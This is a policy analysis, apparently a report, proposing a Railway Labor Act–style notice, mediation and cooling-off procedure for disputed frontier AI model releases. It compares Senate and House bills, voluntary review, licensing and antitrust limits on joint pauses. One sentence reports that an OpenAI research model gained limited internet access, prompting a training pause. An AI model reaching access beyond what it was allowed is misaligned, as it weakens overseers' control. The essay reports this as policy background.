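The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) contains the clearest version of a notice period. According to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The developer would also have to enter the model in a federal registry. The bill defines frontier models by ability rather than by the computing power used to train them, and covers any model that performs at a high level, or could after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

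*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the bill as a plan for "a mandatory secure testing environment", but developers are required only to register and provide access. The NSA cannot approve or block a model, and developers may ignore the security guidance it shares with them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that a model's release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over the results. The 21 days are therefore a pause in which the two sides may talk but are not required to.

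The penalties are lighter than they first look. A developer that fails to give access on time faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. At that minimum, three weeks on the market would cost $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that can afford to train frontier models, though the bill sets no maximum. Before suing, the attorney general must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. The bill sets no deadline for the NSA's guidance, so a developer that gave access late and left its model online could keep owing fines until the agency issued it.

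S.5061 would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to write best practices and develop the tests for deciding which abilities make a model dangerous enough to fall under the law. The board would not judge individual releases. Five federal officials, including the NSA's director, would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers. Some of the rules for members would suit a neutral panel. Members would need top-secret clearances, would have to disclose their financial and employment ties publicly, and could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit.

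Another useful provision would open an NSA test facility to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and to their software suppliers, so they could check how a new model might affect their systems before its public release. The Railway Labor Act gives railway passengers and shippers no comparable role.

Warner's second bill goes further. It did not yet have a number when he asked the Senate on 29 September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main terms:

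- an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls
- developers would give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- developers would have to put safety plans in place
- developers would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security

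Cruz complained that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. His complaint about authority is close to the argument for a neutral board. Commerce imposed the June export controls and then decided when to lift them, and a safety board inside the department would leave it in much the same position. But Cruz may have meant courts rather than technical experts. He was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would let the government block certain models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators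 had not published the text by 14 September.

A court can decide whether officials acted lawfully, but it is poorly suited to working out which filter would satisfy them. Judges also usually get involved after the order has taken effect, when the developer has already been without its customers for some time.

### A deadline in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", published in June 2026, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not stop a deployment. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response to them. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

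In these respects CAISI's role resembles that of an RLA emergency board. They differ most in what happens when the evaluator runs late. OpenAI wants Congress to set a deadline and to let the developer deploy without penalty if CAISI misses it for lack of staff, hardware or time.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, identified the plan's central weakness as automatic permission when the evaluator is overloaded, which means the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She suggested either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or changing the default, for example to a time-limited extension. She also accepted the plan's aim of preventing a single government censor from being able to block a company's release as legitimate.

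Her proposed extension seems the better answer, if it is short and can happen only once. Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never finishing its report. If a missed deadline always favoured the developer, companies would have some reason to submit models when the evaluators are busiest. The number of evaluations should be manageable, since Khan counts only about five frontier developers, although each may release several models a year. She does expect a shortage of experts, whom the government must hire in competition with the companies they would evaluate.

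The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in July by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a more detailed timetable for exchanges between evaluator and developer. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier that is independent of the AI industry. The verifier would assess the company's handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it would do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of receiving it.

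This is a structured exchange, with written positions and short deadlines. But the verifier judges the developer's answer and has no duty to look for terms that a worried agency could also accept. The assessments also follow their own schedule, so the ordinary procedure doesn't require a developer to delay deploying a new model.

### From railways to AI releases

The illustrative design below combines the RLA's stages with the deadlines in these bills. It assumes the simplest case, a dispute between one developer and one federal agency that Congress has chosen to review frontier models.

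The developer first files a written notice with the agency and a new mediation office at least 30 days before release. It also gives them access to the model, its safeguards and the company's own test results, and states who will be able to use the model. Thirty days is the RLA's figure and falls between the 21 days in S.5061 and the 45 in Warner's second bill. A major change to a released model, such as publishing its weights, requires a new notice.

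On a railway, the notice opens the dispute, because it demands changes to a contract the other side may want to keep. Many AI releases probably won't worry anyone, so here a dispute begins only if the agency files a written objection within the 30 days. In the objection, the agency has to name the dangerous ability or the failed safeguard, set out the evidence, and say what change would satisfy it. Cleared staff at the company and the mediation office can see any classified parts. If the agency files no objection, the developer may release the model on the date it announced.

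Both sides must preserve the status quo once notice is given. The developer may not give the model to anyone new, but it can keep testing, repairing and using the model internally. The government may not use export controls, contracts or any other power to impose the restriction the agency is seeking. The FRONTIER Act would similarly bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own emergency orders. A freeze that bound only the developer would give officials little reason to take the mediation seriously.

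Mediation begins with the objection and lasts up to 21 days, the same total as the FRONTIER Act's exchange of 14 and then seven days. The mediation office has the same make-up as the NMB, plus a technical staff. The mediator can summon the parties, meet them separately and suggest terms, but cannot impose any.

The 21-day limit is the design's largest departure from the RLA, whose open-ended mediation puts pressure on both sides of a labour dispute. In a release dispute, an agency that wants a model kept off the market would have little reason to settle, because it has what it wants for as long as mediation continues. A limit protects the developer from indefinite delay, but it also lets a stubborn party wait out the 21 days. The design keeps some of the RLA's uncertainty by allowing the mediator to end the talks early and send the dispute to the board.

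Before that happens, the mediator offers binding arbitration, which either side may refuse. Arbitration would suit narrow technical questions, such as whether a new filter blocks a particular jailbreak.

If either side refuses, a board of three independent experts has 30 days to investigate, as an emergency board does under the Railway Labor Act. The president appoints those emergency boards, but here the president would be in charge of one of the parties. The mediation office therefore chooses the members from a list of cleared experts that it drew up before the dispute. The president would still have some influence, because the president would nominate the office's own members.

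The board runs its own tests and publishes a report, which must state what the model can do beyond existing tools, how well the safeguards work, whether the evidence supports the agency's objection, and what terms the board recommends. A classified annex contains any details that would help an attacker. If the board misses its deadline, it gets one 14-day extension and must explain the delay publicly.

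A final 14-day pause follows the report. Each side must say publicly whether it accepts the recommendations and explain any refusal, much as the parties to a commuter-railway dispute must at a hearing. The hold then ends, and the developer may release the model. The government may use whatever powers other laws give it.

If the agency objects on the last possible day and every stage runs to its limit, the procedure takes 30 + 21 + 30 + 14 = 95 days from the notice. A developer that filed 30 days before its planned release would release 65 days late, or 79 if the board used its extension.

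| Stage | Railway Labor Act | AI design | Nearest provision in a bill or framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days | 30 days, with access to the model | S.5061: 21 days; Warner's second bill: 45 days |
| Start of a dispute | The notice itself | Agency's written objection within the 30 days | None before release |
| Status quo obligation | Binds both sides throughout | Binds both sides throughout | In part: the access periods delay release; the FRONTIER Act limits other federal orders |
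| Mediation | No limit | Up to 21 days | None |
| Offer of binding arbitration | Either side may refuse | Either side may refuse | None |
| Neutral board | 30 days | 30 days, plus one extension of 14 | In part: FRONTIER Act verifiers; CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's framework |
| Published findings | Emergency board's report | Board's report, with a classified annex | FRONTIER Act: redacted assessment; OpenAI's framework: developer publishes the findings and its response |
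| Last pause | 30 days after the report | 14 days after the report | None |

The mediation row needs the most care because several of the bills involve a good deal of consultation. S.5061 provides for guidance and a way to contest the registration of a model, and the FRONTIER Act adds a hearing for developers that challenge an emergency order. Neither bill gives a neutral person the job of helping the two sides agree, and nor do OpenAI's provisions on evaluation. The evidence for Warner's second bill is Roll Call's account, which mentions no mediator. So these proposals include notice, testing and publication but leave out mediation, the stage at which most railway and airline disputes end.

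The design needs a separate procedure for a model already in public use, as Fable was in June, because advance notice no longer helps. The agency may suspend such a model at once if it gives written reasons and says what would end the suspension. The mediator and the board start work the same day. The board's 30 days and the final 14-day pause total 44 days, with no extension, which is within the 45-day limit the FRONTIER Act would place on provisional emergency orders.

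Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable offline on the night of 12 June, but it would have had to give Anthropic its evidence in writing. Independent experts could have started testing Amazon's jailbreak on Fable and competing models that weekend, and the suspension would have had to end by 26 July. Fable actually returned after nineteen days, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only about two weeks, so the procedure might not have made either company's models public any sooner. But Anthropic would have had a legal end date instead of "until further notice", and other developers would have had a published finding to check their own safeguards against.

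## The rival proposals: voluntary review and licensing

A law that delays a disputed release for about three months and then allows it would have opponents on both sides. Supporters of voluntary review think government testing can work without a legal duty to wait, and that such a duty would burden American companies too much. Supporters of licensing think a dangerous model should stay off the market no matter how long the developer and the agency have talked.

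### A few weeks to "kick the tires"

In May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a short, voluntary testing period. A company whose model had materially new abilities would give it to the government's testers at CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose critical infrastructure, local governments or businesses to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps public bodies and companies defend their networks. CISA's director would then judge whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could use an existing federal fund to help the likely targets find and fix weaknesses.

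Unlike the Railway Labor Act, this plan uses the weeks of waiting to protect potential victims, and nobody has to reach an agreement about the model itself. That suits dangers that defenders can address quickly, such as a flaw in widely used software. The plan helps much less if repairs would take months or the danger is biological, and it has no step for resolving disagreements between a developer and an agency about what to do next.

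Ball and Frazier favoured a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted the president could impose a compulsory one. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president make companies prioritise defence contracts and lets officials gather information about industry. President Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require AI testing, but they thought forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit any of the Act's powers. They also expected companies to agree without compulsion, because no company would want it reported that it had skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, or to be blamed for a hacked election because it had launched a model days before the vote. They added that a voluntary framework was the option most likely to keep a mandatory one from being considered.

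Within six weeks the Commerce Department had taken Fable offline with export controls, a power their legal survey had not covered. After that, it was hard to tell whether a company that accepted testing was doing so by choice. By 26 June Ball himself was arguing in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, that the executive order had in practice created involuntary licensing. He wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get its model approved.

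The August review framework did little to clear this up. It was secret, and a company cannot sensibly volunteer for terms it has not seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials had met the leading companies at the White House that week and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

### What a delay costs

Many people who want review to stay voluntary worry mainly about delay. After the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, David Sacks praised Trump's pro-innovation strategy and wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Neil Chilson worried about queues. At the pace of releases he had counted, a 90-day review would keep about six models waiting at any time, and a 30-day review about two.

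Waiting also uses up a model's short commercial life. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described a "very rapid treadmill" on which AI labs constantly overtake one another. A model presumably earns most while it is among the best available, so losing the first weeks is expensive. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors.

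Suppose a model would have six months on the market before losing most of its customers to a better one. If its rivals launch on schedule, a 30-day hold removes about 16 per cent of that time. A dispute that runs through every stage of the illustrative procedure delays release 65 days past the planned date, which removes about 36 per cent. A 240-day hold removes all of it.

The loss is much smaller if every developer has to wait equally long. Each model then arrives a month late, but so does its replacement, so every model still gets its six months. The industry loses a month of new-model sales once, instead of on every release. A notice period that applies to everyone would therefore cause only the smaller loss. The extra 65 days would cause a larger one for the developers affected, because they apply only when an agency has objected to a model. Those developers would have good reason to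 complain if the objection proved unfounded.

The downside of waiting can also be measured by how far AI capabilities advance in the meantime. METR, an independent AI evaluator, tracks the "time horizons" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 109.6 days. At that rate, the frontier's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/109.6) over a wait of *d* days.

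| Length of wait | Where that length comes from | Growth in the frontier's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Access period in S.5061 | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | RLA notice period; maximum access period in the executive order | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | Access period in Warner's second bill | 1.3 times |
| 95 days | Illustrative AI procedure, from notice to release, without an extension | 1.8 times |
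| 240 days | Commuter-railway procedure, from the creation of the first board | 4.6 times |
| 1.3 years | Average airline negotiation | About 20 times |

If the best models could do ten-hour tasks when a wait began, they could do twelve-hour tasks after 30 days and 46-hour tasks after 240 days. These estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate and other developers keep releasing models. They also assume that the delayed model was at the frontier when the wait began, and that METR's tasks, which largely involve software, are a fair guide to general ability. Changes in the growth rate affect the estimates for longer waits most. With a doubling time of four months, the 240-day estimate falls from 46 hours to 39.

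The calculation is a good argument against copying the railway timetable. A model that waited 240 days would be obsolete by the time it was released, and one that waited as long as an average airline contract would be even more out of date. A 30-day wait would leave a model only slightly behind.

But these multiples do not measure harm. A model that can do tasks 1.2 times as long is not necessarily worth 1.2 times as much to its users, who can keep using older models while they wait. The multiples also omit what testing and repairs achieve during the delay. Fast progress strengthens the case for checking each model, since a mistaken release does more damage when the model is more capable. Estimating the net harm would require figures for what users lose each day and the damage a delay prevents.

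An American law can delay American companies while their Chinese rivals carry on. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If attackers can already get the same abilities elsewhere, holding back an American model protects very little and deprives defenders of a tool. That is a strong reason to limit holds to models that add something dangerous to what is already available, and to have evaluators test competing models before they decide.

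The argument is weaker when used against any wait at all. A hold on release does not stop a company from training its next model, and it need not stop the government from using the disputed one. The immediate loss is in sales and users. Chinese open-source models had gained many users in the weeks before Axios' report, but Axios attributed the gain to customers' efforts to cut costs.

### The White House accord

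In September, the administration responded to public concern about AI with another voluntary commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up robust internal controls and to have an independent external auditor check that they work. A committee of each company's board would then review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

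Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord says that Congress might eventually turn its steps into law. But on the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth and said there was no "second place" in the race with China.

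Directors could learn much from independent audits that they would otherwise miss. But the audits check a company's controls, and the commitments that Rugaber and colleagues describe give outsiders no way to contest a particular release. Some of the commitments also covered steps that the companies already took or had promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

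### Company pauses and capability limits

Companies sometimes stop without an order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord, and Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and now runs frontier training without live internet access. This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept a costly interruption when it sees a problem, but weaker evidence that a developer would stop over a danger that only outsiders see, because OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume.

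In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The highest score was 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The scores cover only written commitments, so they may underrate a company that does more than its policy requires.

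Competition makes it harder for a company to promise a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes and examines that statement. The condition matters because a company that stops alone mostly gives competitors the lead. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

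In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* coordinated limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit.

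Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure means a more capable model. He published OpenAI's own figures even though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in TheZvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

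Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he was sceptical of perplexity because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. He added that a company could game the figure, and that a limit based on it would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, so their models could become steadily more capable while staying under the limit.

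Unlike a cooling-off period, a capability limit has no end date. The developer has to wait until somebody decides that its safeguards are good enough. In the essay Felstead discusses, Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If each company decides for itself, its competitors have little reason to trust the decision.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

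Competitors that try to solve this problem by agreement may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among those. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

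The antitrust risk depends on how a pause is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop. A formal agreement carries the most risk, and separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor carry somewhat less. The features that would make a pause credible, such as binding commitments, notification and penalties for defecting, are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an unlawful agreement. Kaplan said labs could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which is probably legally safer but leaves the problem of trust unsolved.

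A safety motive may not protect companies that cooperate from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss. Fear of these consequences can deter even lawful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on the question in 2024 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

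Felstead prefers a statute. A company that stops because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. He has in mind a law that would halt development once a model crosses set capability thresholds, but the same reasoning should apply to a required wait before release.

One of the better arguments for a timed procedure over voluntary review is that a statute would assure each developer that its American competitors must follow the same rules. Developers cannot safely get that assurance by agreement. A statute would also remove some of the uncertainty that investors dislike. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he favoured clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A compulsory 30-day notice period looks more burdensome than an ideal voluntary system, but developers might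 well prefer it to the open-ended restrictions of June 2026.

### Judging a model against a standard

Supporters of licensing object to bargaining over deployment because a mediator looks for terms that both sides can accept, and a developer and an official could both accept an unsafe model. They argue that an evaluator should measure the model against a standard, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines, and that the parties' willingness to compromise should not affect the result.

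Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Before every frontier launch, an independent evaluator would have to judge whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not be released. The evaluator could be CAISI or a government-licensed private auditor. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Sexton also wants decisions to be time-bound and reversible as far as possible, which would prevent some of the trouble Anthropic had with an order lasting "until further notice".

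He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Under the act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

Sexton acknowledges drawbacks to his own proposal. Frontier models come out every few months, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to make a decision. If CAISI made the decisions, a president could use the agency against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Private auditors might be harder for politicians to influence, but they would be paid by the companies they audit and would find it harder to get classified information. He thinks either system would require raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

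*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a fuller approval system, modelled mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It applies to any model whose developer plans to use more than a set amount of computing power, and it begins before training:

1. The developer describes the model, its training schedule and its expected abilities, and the regulator verifies the safety and security measures before authorising training.
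2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model satisfies every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions for deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

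The aviation comparison is attractive because American commercial flying has been very safe. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths since 2010, in a system with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft certifiers have decades of experience with how planes fail. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of equivalent knowledge about AI among the main obstacles, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them. A computing threshold may also catch harmless models, and a developer might evade the rules by using an unapproved model internally.

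In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also used aviation as his template. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse its release. The law would limit this power to those four risks and include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

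The draft that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate would give the government a similar power. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan reported in September. The negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

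### Who has to prove what

Approval and mediation differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators examine a new jailbreak for a month and still cannot tell whether it gives attackers much help. Under an approval system, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so the model stays off the market. Under an RLA-style procedure, the burden of proof is on the agency, so the model comes out when the last pause ends.

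Amodei's proposal and the Senate draft fall between these two, because a power to block a model is not quite the same as licensing. If officials must find an unacceptable risk before they act, the burden of proof is on them, and a model they have doubts about can still be released. Requiring the developer to meet a standard first shifts that burden to the developer. Amodei's essay has wording that supports both versions, and the choice between them would probably matter more in practice than whether the evaluator was public or private.

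| | Voluntary review | RLA-style procedure | Power to block | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must justify their position | Nobody | The agency, to start a dispute | The government, to stop a release | The developer, to release |
| Inconclusive evidence | Developer decides | Release after the last pause | Release, unless the law sets a standard that the developer must meet | No release |
| Evaluator misses its deadline | Developer may release | One extension, then release continues on schedule | Depends on the law | No release until the evaluator finishes |
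| Developer rejects the proposed changes | Developer may release | Developer explains why, waits, then may release | Government may block the release | No release |

The better default depends on the size of the possible harm. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model is released, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. Blocking does less expected damage than releasing when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If the harm would be ten times the lost benefit, blocking makes sense once the chance of danger exceeds about 9 per cent. If it would be a thousand times the benefit, a 0.1 per cent chance is enough. Supporters of licensing tend to have something like the second case in mind, and Sacks and Chilson something closer to the first case or a milder one. The formula shows where the two sides disagree, but it can't settle the matter because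 nobody can measure *p* or *H* well for a new model.

American drug regulation began with a review deadline that favoured manufacturers. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an application. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

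Supporters of licensing could fairly say that Congress abandoned the short review deadline after the thalidomide disaster. Yet the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide under the older law, because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the application. A system can therefore include both a deadline and a power to refuse, but an RLA-style board would have only the deadline.

Supporters of a timed procedure have two good replies to the case for licensing. First, there is not yet a reliable standard to apply. Even with a licensing law, officials and Anthropic would not have known in June how much Amazon's jailbreak mattered. If a board published its reasoning in each dispute, Congress could eventually use those decisions to write a standard. Second, the mediator would not have to bargain over how much danger was acceptable, because several of the combinations of filters, customers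 and dates open to the parties in 2026 might have been safe enough.

They also reply that an agency with the power to refuse a licence can abuse that power by delaying an application, demanding one more test, or treating a disfavoured company more harshly than its rivals. Judges could correct some of this, and constitutional law may limit how far officials can restrict a model's publication, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. Under a procedure with a fixed end, a biased or slow agency that objects can delay deployment by at most a few months.

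Neither reply covers a case in which the board finds convincing evidence of a catastrophic danger and the developer intends to release the model anyway. Supporters of licensing are right that publicity and another two-week pause would be a weak response to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Congress could keep the timed procedure for ordinary disputes but let the hold continue past its end date when the board makes such a finding in one of Amodei's four areas. For those few models, the procedure would become a form of licensing, though the agency would still have to prove the danger.

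## Whether forced delay brings agreement

A timed procedure for AI releases is worthwhile only if most disputes settle before the time runs out. Otherwise, it delays a model by about three months without resolving the dispute. Railways, airlines and their unions have bargained under required mediation and waiting periods for generations, and their experience supports forced delay less than the official success rate suggests.

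### A 97 per cent success rate

The National Mediation Board (NMB) reports that 97 per cent of its mediation cases over its whole history, and nearly 99 per cent since 1980, were resolved without an interruption of service. This is good evidence that strikes are rare under the Railway Labor Act (RLA), but much weaker evidence that the Act is the reason. Strikes cost both sides money in any industry, and the great majority of negotiations end without one even where a union can walk out as soon as its contract expires.

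Nobody knows how many strikes the Act prevented, because nobody knows what share of disputes would have settled without it. If that share was 95 per cent, a 97 per cent success rate means that the Act prevented two of every five strikes that would otherwise have happened. If it was 80 per cent, the Act prevented 17 of every 20. The three AI release disputes of 2026 all ended in agreement without a mediator, so an AI mediation office could probably report an excellent success rate from its first year even if it had no effect.

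The rate also gives every case the same weight. The National Mediation Board's *Annual Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists 28 mediation cases closed in the year to September 2025. One involved radio operators at a single company, and another involved train crews at Union Pacific, one of the largest freight railways. The agency's chairman wrote that all 28 had reached ratified agreements "without any interruption to service". But the report's list of closed cases includes New Jersey Transit's locomotive engineers, who had struck for four days. Counting that case as an interruption lowers the year's figure to 27 of 28, or 96 per cent. One case proves little about the long-run rate, but that rate may count other similar cases as successes.

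The success rate also doesn't reflect how long the parties waited. The annual report gives no durations, but its caseload figures allow a rough estimate. When the number of open cases is stable, the average time a case stays open, in years, equals that number divided by the number closed each year. Over the five years to September 2025, the NMB had about 50 cases open at a time and closed about 31 a year, so the average case spent roughly 50 / 31 = 1.6 years in mediation. A few dormant cases could inflate that average. The estimate also excludes the direct talks before mediation and any cooling-off periods after it.

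The Dunlop II Committee (2010), which reviewed the NMB's work, heard complaints that mediation too often drifted without focus. The committee blamed the parties for some of this but found that the NMB sometimes failed to manage the process forcefully. So part of the delay under the Act came from unfocused mediation rather than a deliberate effort to press the parties to settle.

### Fewer airline strikes, more sickouts

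Strikes at major US airlines became less frequent as contract negotiations grew longer, as we would expect if longer waits prevent strikes. GAO's *Airline Labor Relations* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the median time the airlines and their unions took to agree a contract rose from 9 months to 15 after 1990. The airlines had 12 strikes between deregulation in 1978 and 1990, or about one a year, and four afterwards, or about one every three years.

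The longer talks may have had little to do with the decline in airline strikes. Strikes became much less common across the American economy over the same decades, including in industries outside the RLA. As strikes declined, airline workers also applied more pressure through sickouts and similar actions, ten of which courts recognised. The GAO found that these actions hurt passengers more clearly than slow negotiations did, with fewer flights on time, more complaints and less traffic. A count of strikes leaves out these actions, and it counts a 24-minute strike the same as a 15-day one.

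Much of the variation in how long airline talks last comes from which airline and union are bargaining, and little comes from economic conditions. Some pairs settle much faster than others under the same statute. The relationship between the two sides probably matters at least as much as the procedure.

### Three years on Long Island

The Long Island Rail Road dispute of 2023 to 2026 went through every stage the Act provides for. The railway carries about 270,000 people a day between New York City and its eastern suburbs. Its parent is the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), a state body, so the dispute followed the procedure for commuter railways, which includes two emergency boards.

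The railway's contracts with five unions, which represent about 3,500 workers or half of its unionised staff, became open to change in June 2023. The railway sent the engineers' union 75 proposals and the clerical workers' union, TCU, 74. The two sides then argued for months about whether the unions could bargain as a group. Four of the five applied for mediation in early 2024 before holding any bargaining sessions with the railway, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 253* (2025). TCU reached a tentative deal, but its members voted it down.

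By November 2024 the railway had accepted the raises of 3, 3 and 3.5 per cent that the unions wanted for the first three years. Five other unions, representing about the other half of the unionised staff, had already settled for the same figures. The railway and the remaining unions took another eighteen months to resolve whether the contract should cover a fourth year, how large that year's raise should be, and whether workers should give up some work rules in return. One such rule gives engineers an extra day's pay if they drive both an electric and a diesel train on the same day (MTA, *LIRR Labor Update*, 2026).

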